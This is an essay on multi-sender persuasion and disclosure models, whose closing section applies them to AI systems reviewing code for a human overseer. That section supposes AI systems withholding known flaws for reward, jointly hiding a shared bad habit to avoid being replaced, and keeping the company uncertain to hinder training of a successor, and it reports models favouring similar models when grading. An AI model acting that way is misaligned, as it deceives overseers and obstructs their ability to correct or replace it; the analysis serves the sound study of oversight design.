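Banerjee and colleagues show that when identical senders care only about being chosen, full revelation gives the receiver at most four times her payoff in any equilibrium. With *N* senders, at least one is chosen no more than 1/*N* of the time. He could run a test that flags only the top 2/*N* of his possible qualities. If his rivals' best result fell below the average flagged quality more than half the time, he would be chosen more than 1/*N* of the time, so he would gain by switching to this test.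 In equilibrium, their best result must therefore reach that average at least half the time, which gives the receiver a payoff of at least half the average. The average is at least half of what full revelation could give her, so her equilibrium payoff is at least a quarter of her full-revelation payoff.

If the senders differ in their prospects and some also care about their own quality, the proven multiple rises to 22.19, though the multiple in the paper's worst example only approaches 2. These guarantees require that no choice can harm the receiver. Suppose that in the ten-sender case a good proposal is worth 0.48 to her and a bad one is worth −0.52, and she must still pick one. The senders behave as before, because they care only about being chosen. She gets about 0.006 on average, compared with 0.13 under full revelation.

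So far, the qualities of the proposals have been unrelated. If they are correlated, evidence about one proposal is also evidence about the other, so the senders come closer to investigating a common state. Au and Kawai found in *Competitive Disclosure of Correlated Information* that correlation can weaken the incentive to disclose, because a sender with good news should expect his rival to have good news too. But as the correlation approaches its maximum, both senders disclose everything.

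### A decision rule that makes honesty pay

Teja and colleagues give an exact condition for honesty between two sellers whose products may be correlated. The buyer picks the product more likely to be good, buys nothing if both are probably bad, and breaks ties by a lottery with fixed odds. Truthful reporting is an equilibrium if, for each seller, the probability that only their product is good is at most their chance of winning the lottery times the probability that both products are good. A lottery can meet this condition for both sellers only if both products are good at least as often as exactly one is.

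For example, suppose each product is good with probability 0.64. If the products' qualities are independent, both are good 41 percent of the time and exactly one is good 46 percent of the time, so no lottery works. In an example from the paper, the probability is also 0.64 but the qualities are positively correlated. Both products are then good 49 percent of the time and exactly one is good 30 percent of the time, and a fair lottery is enough.

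When the condition fails, the buyer can still restore honesty by announcing a different decision rule before the sellers choose their experiments. In the simplest version, she draws a state at random according to her posterior and acts as if it were true. If she thinks there is a 60 percent chance that only seller A's product is good and a 40 percent chance that neither is, she buys from A 60 percent of the time. Under the ordinary rule she would always buy from him, which gives him a reason to mix bad products with good ones.

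This rule makes each seller's chance of a sale a linear function of the buyer's posterior. Posteriors average to the prior, so a seller cannot change his total sales. Truthful reports are therefore an equilibrium for any prior that gives every combination of qualities positive probability. When the sellers are truthful, the buyer is certain of the state, so she always draws the true state and never makes a mistake. Teja and colleagues extend the rule to any number of sellers.

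But a seller who can't gain by lying under this rule can't gain by telling the truth either, so silence is also an equilibrium. The buyer has the same problem as the receiver who pays senders in proportion to a score. Teja and colleagues' theorem guarantees only that a truthful equilibrium exists.

A stricter rule that also meets their conditions removes the bad equilibria. The buyer makes the same random draw but refuses any product the evidence hasn't proved good. A seller then loses possible sales whenever he lets a good product be confused with a bad one, so he does best to reveal everything, whatever his rival does. The buyer must be prepared to turn down even a product that is 99 percent likely to be good. She wouldn't want to do that once she had seen the evidence, so the rule works only if the sellers believe she will stick to it.

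## Commitment, order of moves and cost

The strict buyer must keep her word after seeing the evidence. Most of the theorems so far assume that the senders commit too, that they choose at the same time, and that evidence costs them nothing. Real advocates usually speak in turn, pay for their research and know things they would rather not say.

### Evidence that senders can hide but also prove

The equilibrium outcomes in Gentzkow and Kamenica's model stay the same if senders can withhold their results but can't forge them, because the judge treats silence as bad news. If a prosecutor runs a finer investigation and withholds several of its possible results, the judge learns only what a coarser investigation would have told her. Every experiment is already available to the prosecutor, so he could have run the coarser one openly, and being able to hide results gives him no new options.

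Older work on disclosure assumes that senders already know the state. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, let such senders be as vague as they like, as long as they don't lie. A prosecutor under this rule can no longer use the scheme that convicts 60 percent of defendants, because he can't incriminate the innocent. If he can prove guilt whenever the defendant is guilty, the judge treats silence as a sign of innocence and convicts exactly the 30 percent who are guilty. One informed sender is enough to bring out the truth here, if the judge knows what the prosecutor wants and knows that he would have proof if the defendant were guilty.

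Competition can replace that scepticism when the receiver is naive. Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, all equally likely, and a buyer who hears nothing expects a 3. A lone seller proves his quality when it is 4 or 5 and keeps quiet when it is 1 or 2, so the buyer overestimates bad products. A rival who gains from a low estimate, and can also prove the quality, will reveal the 1s and 2s. If the seller of a 3 says only that his product is "at least 3", hoping that the buyer will expect a 4, the rival proves that it is exactly 3. The buyer then reaches the right estimate every time without thinking about anyone's motives. In general, this works only if, whenever the receiver would otherwise make the wrong decision, some party prefers the right one and can prove the case for it.

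The attorneys in the main model know nothing that the judge doesn't. A real defence lawyer may have private information about his client's guilt, and his choice of test might reveal it. Ravindran and Cui found that zero-sum senders with private information still reveal everything in every equilibrium, except in a knife-edge case of preferences. Their result assumes that this information is bounded, meaning that no sender starts out arbitrarily close to certain. The first step of their original argument still holds, because a sender can run an experiment that reveals the state whatever he already knows.

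### Claims that nobody can check

Proof matters most when the senders are completely opposed. Suppose both attorneys know whether the defendant is guilty but can only assert it. The chance of conviction depends on their claims and on how the judge reacts to them. The prosecutor wants to raise that chance and the defence attorney wants to lower it, whether or not the defendant is guilty, so they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. All equilibria of a zero-sum game give the players the same payoffs, so the judge convicts the guilty and the innocent equally often, and she could do just as well by acquitting everybody without listening.

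Unverifiable claims can be useful only if the senders care somewhat about the truth. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study two experts who both know the state and speak one after the other. In a simple version, each expert wants the decision to move with the state but stay a fixed distance above or below it.

For example, a minister wants a budget to match the true need, and her first adviser wants it 10 higher. If she believed his figures, he would always add 10, so he can credibly tell her only roughly how large the need is. She then brings in a second adviser, who wants the budget 10 lower than the need. She announces that she will adopt the first adviser's figure unless the second objects, in which case she will cut that figure by 20. Suppose the true need is 50.

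| First adviser's figure | Budget if the second objects | Does he object? | Final budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (the truth) | 30 | No, because 50 and 30 are equally far from the 40 he wants | 50 |
| 55 | 35 | Yes | 35 |
| 80 | 60 | Yes | 60 |

The first adviser is much worse off if he exaggerates a little, but gets exactly the 60 he wanted if he exaggerates a lot. Krishna and Morgan prove that no equilibrium reveals the whole truth if each expert speaks only once. The decision-maker still always gains from consulting two experts with opposite biases, and she may learn the whole truth if the first can answer the second's objection. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one.

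Senders can reveal more when the decision has several parts. Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, showed how to question each sender only about a matter on which he has no reason to mislead. Suppose the minister sets a health budget and a defence budget. Adviser A wants both to be 10 too high. Adviser B wants health to be 10 too high and defence 10 too low. A's bias doesn't affect the difference between the two budgets, and B's doesn't affect their total, so she asks A for the difference and B for the total, and works out both budgets from their answers.

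To check that A has no reason to lie, suppose B has truthfully reported the total and A overstates the difference by *d*. The health budget rises by *d*/2 and the defence budget falls by *d*/2. If A's loss is the sum of the squared distances from what he wants, it becomes

(10 − *d*/2)² + (10 + *d*/2)² = 200 + *d*²/2,

which is smallest when *d* is zero. The method works because the advisers agree with the minister about different things. It fails if their biases point in exactly opposite directions, because both are then unbiased about the same quantity and she has nobody to ask about the other one.

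### Speaking in turn

In a lawsuit over whether Harvard discriminated against Asian American applicants, each side hired an economist. The two analysed the same admissions data, reached very different conclusions and published rebuttals of each other's reports. Li and Norman use this case to motivate their model, in which each sender sees the earlier experiments before choosing his own. Results are again verifiable, and senders can choose any experiment.

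The model is solved backwards. The last sender adds nothing at beliefs where he has nothing to gain. The sender before him knows this and chooses among those beliefs, and so on back to the first. A sender may therefore keep quiet because of what his evidence would lead a later sender to add.

Suppose a regulator thinks a chemical is harmful with probability 0.8. She bans it if that probability is at least 0.6, restricts its use if the probability is between 0.3 and 0.6, and otherwise does nothing. A firm that makes protective equipment earns 1 if she restricts the chemical, because people will keep using it and need protection. It earns 0.5 from clean-up work if she bans the chemical, and 0 if she does nothing. A campaign group gains 1 from a ban and nothing otherwise.

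If the firm is the only sender, it funds a study that leaves the regulator either certain of harm or just under 60 percent sure of it, about equally often. This gives the firm an average payoff of nearly 0.75, compared with 0.5 if it says nothing. But suppose the group speaks next. Whenever the regulator is just under 60 percent sure, the group can add a little evidence that usually pushes her up to 60 percent and occasionally proves the chemical safe. The firm then gets a ban nearly every time and no action otherwise, which is slightly worse for it than the certain ban it gets by staying silent.

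| Who speaks | What the regulator learns | Her decision |
|---|---|---|
| Firm alone | Either certainty of harm or a belief of about 0.6 | Ban about half the time, restriction otherwise |
| Group alone | Nothing | Always a ban |
| Firm first, then group | Nothing | Always a ban |
| Group first, then firm | Everything | Ban 80% of the time, no action otherwise |
| Both at once | Everything | Ban 80% of the time, no action otherwise |

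When the group speaks first, it reveals everything, because otherwise the firm would run its study and halve the number of bans. Li and Norman prove that, except under special preferences, adding a sender who speaks before all the others never makes the equilibrium less informative. Adding a sender who speaks last can make it less informative, as happens here when the group is added after the firm.

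The table also illustrates why taking turns never produces a more informative equilibrium than choosing simultaneously. In the simultaneous game, a belief survives only if no sender would gain from any further experiment. It survives more easily when senders take turns, because a sender ignores gains that a later sender would cancel. *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure* (Hu and Sobel, 2018) gives a similar intuition for its own disclosure model: senders have weaker incentives to disclose when they learn what others have reported. Speaking last helps the group, which gets 1 instead of the 0.8 it gets when both senders speak at once. Li and Norman find that the last sender always prefers taking turns when the two outcomes can be ranked by informativeness.

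Every equilibrium outcome of their model can also arise with the first sender supplying all the evidence and the others staying silent. Wenhao Wu's *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (2018) reaches this result independently and calls such equilibria silent. So when one side produces all the evidence, the other side may still have mattered, because the threat of a reply may have determined what the first side disclosed.

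Allowing rebuttals mostly makes no difference either. A sender who speaks twice can save anything he would have said the first time for the second, so the earlier turn doesn't change which beliefs are stable. The exception is an extra turn at the very start, which can let a sender choose among several stable outcomes. For unverifiable claims, Krishna and Morgan found that rebuttals do make a difference. Li and Norman suggest that courts allow repeated rebuttals because people have private information or can follow only so much in a single argument, and their model excludes both.

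Whether the order matters depends on the uncertain beliefs at which the receiver is about to switch from one action to another. If at least one sender would rather reveal everything than stop at each such belief, all equilibria reveal the truth, whether the senders move in turn, in any order, or choose simultaneously. The prosecutor and the defence attorney meet this condition, because the judge convicts at a belief of 0.5 and the defence attorney would rather reveal everything than stop there. The firm and the campaign group don't, because the regulator bans the chemical at a belief of 0.6 and both prefer that to full revelation. Zero-sum senders don't always meet it either. Ravindran and Cui report that full revelation is guaranteed for fewer zero-sum preferences when senders move in turn than when they choose simultaneously.

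### When senders randomise

Gentzkow and Kamenica's theorems cover only senders who each choose one experiment without randomizing. Suppose a prosecutor's colleague tosses a coin to choose between two investigations. Each incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, but the two never incriminate the same innocent person. A prosecutor who wants to duplicate his colleague's investigation must guess which one to copy, and if he guesses wrong, the two investigations together reveal who is guilty. More generally, a sender who doesn't know what evidence his rivals will provide can't choose his own to fill the gaps in theirs. The evaluator can therefore be left with an uncertain belief even though some sender would like to add evidence at that belief.

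One example in Li and Norman's 2018 note, in which an extra sender reduces information, relies on an equilibrium of this kind. In such cases, and when senders can't correlate their experiments, the comparison between formats can also be reversed, with speaking in turn revealing more than some equilibria of the simultaneous game. This is because an extra sender who speaks first can't reduce information when senders take turns. Full revelation is still an equilibrium of the simultaneous game in these examples, but the senders need not play it.

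### Paying people to look for evidence

If evidence is expensive, someone also has to be motivated to look for it. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that opposed advocates can be cheaper to motivate than one neutral investigator.

Suppose a council can expand a programme, cut it or leave it alone. One search can find evidence for expansion and another can find evidence for cuts. Each costs 1 and succeeds 40 percent of the time, independently of the other. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the council changes nothing. The council can't observe how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on its final decision.

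Suppose a single investigator gets a bonus whenever the council changes the programme. The council makes a change 40 percent of the time after one search and 48 percent of the time after two. The increase is only 8 percentage points because the second search's findings sometimes cancel the first's. The second search costs him 1, so he will run it only if the bonus is at least 12.5. With a bonus of 12.5, the council pays 6 on average for two searches that cost 2 in total. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second one would not make a change more likely, so no bonus for changing the programme would get him to run both.

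Now suppose the council hires two advocates and pays each only if it adopts his side's proposal. An advocate who searches wins if he succeeds and his opponent fails, which happens 24 percent of the time. One who doesn't search never wins. A bonus of about 4.2 is enough to make each of them search, and the council pays 2 on average, which equals the cost of the two searches. The advocates cost less because neither minds ruining the other's case.

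Competition can have the opposite effect when senders have their own stakes and can conceal what they find. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) analyse this in *Investment in Concealable Information by Biased Experts*, for senders whose payoffs are linear in the receiver's belief. Suppose a defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the prosecutor's payoff is the judge's belief in guilt. The prosecutor secretly chooses how much to spend on an investigation, which reveals the truth to him with probability *p*. He presents proof of guilt if he finds it and hides proof of innocence.

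If the judge expects him to search this hard and hears nothing, her belief in guilt falls to (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*). Proof of guilt would raise it from there to 1. Since the defendant is guilty half the time, the value of a small increase in the probability of finding out the truth is

0.5 × (1 − (1 − *p*)/(2 − *p*)) = 0.5/(2 − *p*)

per unit of probability. Now add a defence attorney who searches equally hard and reveals only proof of innocence. When the defendant is guilty, the defence attorney has nothing to show, and the judge counts that silence in the prosecutor's favour. If neither attorney presents anything, her belief is 0.5. The prosecutor then has less to gain from proof, and the value of extra search falls to 0.25.

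Adding a second attorney can greatly reduce search effort. Suppose a search that finds the truth with probability *p* costs 0.22*p* + 0.05*p*², so each extra unit of probability costs 0.22 + 0.1*p*. A lone prosecutor's benefit from each extra unit always exceeds this cost, so he searches until he is sure to find the truth, and the judge always learns it. When the two attorneys search equally hard, each stops at *p* = 0.3. The judge then learns the truth only 30 percent of the time and guesses otherwise, reaching the right verdict in 65 percent of all cases. There are also equilibria in which one attorney does all the searching. Kartik, Lee and Suen conclude that a decision-maker may prefer one biased expert to two, even if the second is biased the other way.

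Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating*, connect this to the more general result that someone who disagrees with the receiver expects further information to move her, on average, towards his view. A prosecutor who knows that the defendant is guilty therefore expects the defence's evidence, or its absence, to help him, so he loses less by having no proof of his own.

Presenting evidence can be costly even for someone who already has it. In *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* (Emons and Fluet, 2019), parties weigh the cost of reporting against its effect on the decision and typically leave something out. Emons and Fluet find that the decision-maker may do better by barring one party from reporting.

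Suppose a judge must set damages between 0 and 100. The right amount is most likely to be near 50, and the probability falls in a straight line to zero at each end. The plaintiff and the defendant both know the right amount, and either can prove it at a cost of 10. If only the plaintiff may report, he does so when the amount is above 30. When he is silent, the judge awards 20, the average of the amounts he would hide. If both may report, the plaintiff reports amounts above 60 and the defendant reports amounts below 40. The judge awards 50 when neither reports.

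| Who may report | Amounts that stay hidden | Share of cases with no report | Judge's average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff only | Below 30 | 18% | 9 |
| Both | 40 to 60 | 36% | 11.3 |

When both parties are present, the judge no longer holds silence against either one in particular, so each can stay silent about middling amounts, which are the most common. Hearing both lowers reporting costs but makes the judge less accurate.

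These results differ mainly in where the senders' incentives come from. In Dewatripont and Tirole's model, the council designs the rewards and benefits because an advocate who doesn't search gets nothing. In the other two models, the senders already have a stake in the decision. Much of their incentive to produce evidence comes from what the receiver would infer from their silence, and a second sender can weaken that inference.

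### Experiments with human senders

In Wu and Ye's laboratory experiment, two opposed senders revealed more than a single sender did, but not everything. Wu and Ye also recorded the errors behind this shortfall. They assigned 92 students to the one-sender version and 105 to the two-sender version. Each student kept the same role for 30 rounds and met randomly drawn partners in every round.

The second sender's best reply to a biased report of red was to use his own biased device, but he did so only 56 percent of the time. If the two biased devices then disagreed, the receiver should have sided with the second sender, and she did so 77 percent of the time. We can use these figures to work out how often a first sender with the biased device would get the guess he wanted. (The calculation assumes that receivers make no mistakes when the evidence is conclusive.)

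| Second sender's reply to a biased report of red | How often he chose it | Red guesses if the receiver makes no mistakes | Red guesses with receivers' actual mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device biased towards blue | 56% | 24% | 29% |
| Accurate device | 31% | 30% | 30% |
| No device | 14% | 44% | 37% |

If opponents and receivers made no mistakes, first senders would win 24 percent of the time with the biased device and 30 percent with the accurate one. With the mistakes people actually made, the average for the biased device rises to about 30 percent, which explains why first senders earned the same with either device. Wu and Ye fitted a model in which people make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. It predicted that first senders would use the biased device 54 percent of the time and the accurate one 46 percent. The actual figures were 48 and 34 percent.

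In the remaining 17 percent of rounds, first senders chose no device, which the model predicts almost never happens. Wu and Ye suspect that some students didn't understand the game. When they excluded students who often made this choice, first senders used the accurate device in 41 percent of the last ten rounds, compared with 22 percent for lone senders. Greater openness by first senders then accounted for half of the overall improvement instead of a quarter. In the full sample, the increase in first senders' use of the accurate device wasn't statistically significant, although Wu and Ye list it among their findings in the published abstract (2023). They propose a version in which both senders choose at the same time, but they didn't run it.

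In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and Palfrey (2012) ran an experiment in which two opposed senders could each pay for more public evidence about the state before a decision-maker acted. In theory, when one side's costs rise, that side buys less evidence and its opponent buys more. Subjects responded to costs as predicted, and when they departed from the theory, they bought too much evidence more often than too little.

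Competition also made receivers better off in an experiment where senders could withhold verifiable facts (Sheth 2019, *Disclosure of information under competition*). Receivers were too optimistic about what a silent sender was hiding, and competition did little to correct this. But competition led senders to disclose more, and receivers benefited, much as one would expect from Milgrom and Roberts's argument about naive receivers.

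The results are less encouraging when senders can lie. *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (Lai, Lim and Wang, 2015) and *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Vespa and Wilson, 2016) tested Battaglini's method. Both found strong support for it when the questions for the two senders were unrelated, but not in more complicated settings. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two competing senders with private preferences exaggerated more and more until communication broke down. In *Welfare and competition in expert advice markets* (Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, 2024), two equally informed senders with conflicting interests could misreport at a cost. Decision-makers learned no more from two senders than from one, and what the senders spent on misreporting left them worse off.

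Some of the difficulty lies with the receiver. Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2019), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, compared a legislature advised by one committee with one advised by several committees with different preferences. The additional committees didn't provide significantly more information. The researchers attribute this to the legislature becoming confused by having more to take in. The theory rules out such confusion by assuming that the receiver takes in all the evidence without effort.

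## Testing the assumptions on AI systems and one evaluator

The theorems so far have dealt with lawyers, lobbyists and firms. To see how well they carry over to AI, suppose a human overseer at a company must decide whether to deploy a piece of code, and three AI systems submit evidence about it. The state is whether the code is safe or has a serious flaw. The systems are the senders and the overseer is the receiver. A system's experiment is its whole procedure for testing code and reporting the results. We can describe this procedure by how often it produces each report on safe code and on flawed code.

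Systems A and B earn a reward if the overseer deploys the code, and system C earns one if she rejects it. (A system "wants" a verdict only in the sense that it behaves as if it were maximising that reward.) Her prior probability that the code is safe is 0.6. She considers deploying flawed code nine times as bad as rejecting safe code, so she deploys only if she is at least 90 percent sure that the code is safe.

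If A were the only sender, it would run a test that passes all safe code and one sixth of flawed code. Out of 100 programs, 60 safe ones and about 7 flawed ones would pass. The overseer would be exactly 90 percent sure that a passing program is safe, so she would deploy all 67. If C were the only sender, it would submit nothing and she would reject everything. When all three compete, the theorems of Gentzkow and Kamenica and of Ravindran and Cui both imply that she learns the truth and deploys exactly the 60 safe programs. This holds even though two systems are on the same side, because doubling C's payoff makes the three payoffs add up to a constant.

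This conclusion is a deduction from the theorems, not a measurement, and it relies on several premises that may be false of AI systems.

### Fixed weights and unseen policies

In the model of Collina and colleagues, each developer commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its system continues any conversation. Their example is fixing a model's weights and deploying it. Fixing the weights satisfies half of the commitment assumption, because neither the developer nor the system can then adopt a new policy after seeing the test results. A may read the code before it decides which tests to run, but the weights determine that decision too, so the whole procedure still counts as one experiment.

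The other half of the assumption is that the receiver knows the policy, as the user in Collina and colleagues' model does. A real overseer sees only A's report on this program. To interpret it, she needs to know how often A approves flawed code, and she can't learn that by inspecting A's weights.

Suppose she believes that A passes one sixth of flawed code, when it really passes half. A then passes 80 programs out of 100, and she deploys them all, thinking that 10 percent are flawed when 25 percent are. A more suspicious overseer may instead reason that a system whose policy she can't see would do best to pass everything, and so ignore A's passes even if its tests are strict.

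She could try A on programs whose flaws she already knows. Suppose she gives it 60 flawed programs and it passes 10. A standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of flawed code that A passes runs from about 9 to 28 percent. Her belief after a pass should therefore be between 0.84 and 0.94, so she still can't tell whether it should reach 0.9. The estimate also assumes that A treats her trial programs like any others.

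She needs to know much less about the system when she can check its evidence for herself. If C submits an input that makes the program fail, she can run the program on that input, and how C found it doesn't matter. Reports of safety are harder to check, because they usually mean only that a search found nothing. If she knew that C would find and submit any flaw, she could conclude from its silence that the code was safe, much as silence is informative in Milgrom and Roberts's model of disclosure. But then she would need to know how well C searches.

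### Choosing what to reward

Unlike a court, which can't choose what a prosecutor wants, a company can choose what it rewards its AI systems for. In theory, rewarding them for the evaluator's verdict works well because, whenever she is uncertain, either A or C gains by adding evidence, as one of the two attorneys does. If the rewards are instead proportional to the probability of safety she states, the systems are indifferent to how much she learns, as with the linear score discussed earlier, and may all stay silent.

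Developers may still prefer to reward the stated probability, because it gives a system credit for evidence that moves the overseer part of the way to a different verdict. Suppose they compromise by basing 5 percent of A's reward on the verdict and 95 percent on the probability. The theorems apply again, but as with the nearly linear score, A has little reason to produce evidence. If the others are silent, A's favourite test raises the chance of deployment from 0 to 67 percent, which is worth 0.05 × 0.67 = 0.033 to A. If the company charges A more than that for computing time, A won't run the test.

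The company could also reward all three systems according to how accurate the overseer's final belief is. If each system loses the squared distance between her belief and the truth, it expects to lose *p*(1 − *p*) when she believes the code is safe with probability *p*. Its payoff curve then bends upward everywhere, so even a lone system would reveal everything. But the company would need to find out whether the code was in fact safe. It can watch deployed code for failures, but rejected code never runs, so it would have to investigate some of the rejected programs in another way.

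These inferences assume that systems pursue the rewards they are trained on. The theorems depend on what a system actually pursues, and training it on a reward doesn't guarantee that it will pursue it in new situations.

### Aims that opposed systems share

Systems that disagree about the verdict may agree about something else. Suppose a flaw can come either from a slip or from a bad habit that all three systems have. The prior probability is 0.3 for a flaw caused by a slip and 0.1 for one caused by the habit. The company will replace all three systems if it comes to think that this code probably contains a flaw caused by the habit.

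If the overseer learns only that the code is flawed, she assigns a probability of 0.25 to the habit being to blame, and the company keeps the systems. No system gains by telling her more, because she has already decided to reject the code and further evidence could only make the systems more likely to be replaced. So in one equilibrium, she always reaches the right verdict but doesn't learn about the habit.

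The problem is worse when the systems want to hide the fact on which the verdict depends, as in the trial of the confessed terrorist. Suppose the company will also use the evidence to train a replacement for all three systems. The more certain the company is whether this code is safe, the better the replacement will be, so each system gains from keeping the company uncertain. As in the trial, let this uncertainty be worth *cp*(1 − *p*) to each system. Let deployment be worth 1 to A and B and −1 to C.

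The reasoning from the trial rules out any uncertain belief within 1/√*c* of the point where the verdict changes. That point was 0.5 in the trial, which left room for doubt on both sides, but here it is 0.9, which leaves little room above it. If *c* is below 100, the overseer deploys the code only when she is certain that it is safe. When she rejects it, her probability that it is safe can be anything up to 0.9 − 1/√*c*. The table describes the least informative equilibrium.

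| Shared interest *c* | Beliefs in safety that can remain | Programs deployed | Share of rejected programs that are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | at most 0.4, or 1 | 33% | 40% |
| 9 | at most 0.57, or 1 | 8% | 57% |
| 16 | at most 0.65, or 1 | 0% | 60% |

In these cases the shared aim never leads her to deploy flawed code, but it makes her reject more and more safe code. When *c* is 16, all three systems can stay silent and she rejects everything.

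Adding a fourth system with no interest in keeping the secret solves the problem, but only if that system prefers deployment. The only uncertain beliefs left are ones at which the evaluator would reject the code, so this system would gain by adding evidence whenever she held one. A system that preferred rejection would have no reason to add any.

### Systems that report only on their own work

A company might ask each system to report only on what it wrote, since each knows its own work best. The systems would then be in the same position as the drug firms that could test only their own products.

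Suppose C wrote one part of the program, which is safe with probability 0.8, and A and B wrote the rest, which is safe with probability 0.75. If the two parts are independent, the whole program is safe with probability 0.6, as before. C does better if the overseer rejects the program, so it submits no evidence about its part. Even if A and B prove that the rest is safe, the overseer's belief that the whole program is safe rises only to 0.8. She therefore rejects every program, although 60 percent of them are safe. Full revelation isn't even an equilibrium, because C would do better by withdrawing its evidence. If every system could run any test on the whole program, the theorems would apply again.

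According to Gentzkow and Kamenica, the assumption that senders can run any experiment also fails if one sender has better access to some kinds of information, if senders can't avoid learning certain things, or if the available tests are coarse. All three conditions seem likely for AI systems that review code. Another of their assumptions, that senders can correlate their evidence in any way, is easier to satisfy. In their example, all the senders can see the results of a fixed set of experiments, and each chooses only what to report. A log of test results that all three systems can read would come close to this.

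### Mistakes that systems have in common

The theorems also assume that each system can find out the truth. Language models often make the same mistakes, which seems to threaten this assumption. Researchers have measured how much these mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' wrong answers on two public leaderboards, one with answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with answers from 349 models to 12,032. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the comparison includes only questions that both models got wrong. On the first leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the second, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company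 agreed more often than others, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

A measure that corrects for accuracy shows the same trend. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, took the agreement between two models, subtracted the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracy, and divided the difference by its largest possible value. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes.

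Goel and colleagues also had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine tended to give higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen model marked 71 percent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but 67 percent of a Llama model's. The Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions, scoring 51 percent to the smaller Qwen model's 41 percent.

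In the closest match to the code example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, to pick the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. But the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For estimating an average, three judges with this correlation are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56) = 1.4 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher average error correlation, 0.77, between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

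To see what such a correlation means for the overseer, suppose that two systems miss a flaw with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and that their errors have correlation *ρ*. The probability that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

a formula that Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply to pairs of models that check the same claims. Two systems that each miss 10 percent of flaws would both miss 1 percent if their errors were independent. With a correlation of 0.56, both would miss 6 percent.

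Choosing systems from different families only slightly reduces how often they accept the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, using the models' internal activations to tell which claims they accepted. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models in these pairs accepted 8.9 percent of the false claims, compared with 9.8 percent for pairs from the same family.

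Asking the same system again doesn't remove a shared error either. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made numerical estimates. Each model's repeated answers to a question varied independently around its own average, but the averages of different models tended to be wrong in the same direction, with a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.8.

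### Why correlation alone doesn't break the theorems

Correlated errors make a vote among systems less reliable, but the persuasion theorems don't rely on votes, and they allow the senders' evidence to be correlated. They depend on whether a sender who would gain from revealing the truth is able to do so.

We can't tell this from error correlations. The table shows two ways three systems might miss flaws in 100 flawed programs. In both, each system misses 10 flaws, each pair misses 5 of the same flaws, and the error correlation between any two systems is 0.44.

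| Who misses the flaw | First pattern | Second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| No system | 85 | 80 |
| Exactly one system | 0 | 15 |
| Exactly two systems | 15 | 0 |
| All three systems | 0 | 5 |

A majority vote would miss 15 flaws under the first pattern and only 5 under the second. But an overseer who relies on evidence does better under the first pattern, because at least one system can show her each flaw. Under the second, no system can show her those 5, whatever reward she offers.

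A system that finds a flaw also needs an incentive to report it. In the code example, only C gains from a rejection, and C misses 10 flaws under either pattern. A or B can detect at least half of those 10 but earns more by not reporting them. If the company instead pays enough to any system that proves a flaw, the overseer learns of all 100 flaws under the first pattern and 95 under the second.

A mistake shared by all the systems is therefore much more serious than correlation in itself. Suppose all three miss the same 5 percent of flaws and reveal everything else. When none of them reports a flaw, the overseer's belief that the code is safe should be 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.97. She deploys the code at that belief, although she is never certain that it is safe.

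If the shared blind spot covers more than one sixth of flaws, her belief can't reach 0.9 and she rejects everything. The systems' payoffs are then the same whatever they reveal, so they have no reason to report even the flaws they can see. This assumes she knows how large the blind spot is. If she doesn't know it exists, she will mistake the absence of reported flaws for proof of safety.

### How often every system is wrong

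The overseer therefore needs to know how often all the systems fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that pairwise correlations can't determine this rate for three or more models, and counts the joint failures directly. On 330 mathematics questions, all 67 models tested got the same 17 wrong, or 5.2 percent. On 63 hard programming problems, which Chen graded by running the code, all 18 models tested failed the same 5, or 7.9 percent.

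The second estimate is based on so few joint failures that its 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 2.6 to 17.6 percent. With a blind spot of 7.9 percent, our overseer would be 95 percent sure of safety when no system reports a flaw, so she would deploy. She would be just under 90 percent sure if the blind spot were 17.6 percent, and would reject everything. This is only a rough comparison, because Chen measured failures to write correct code, not failures to spot flaws in it.

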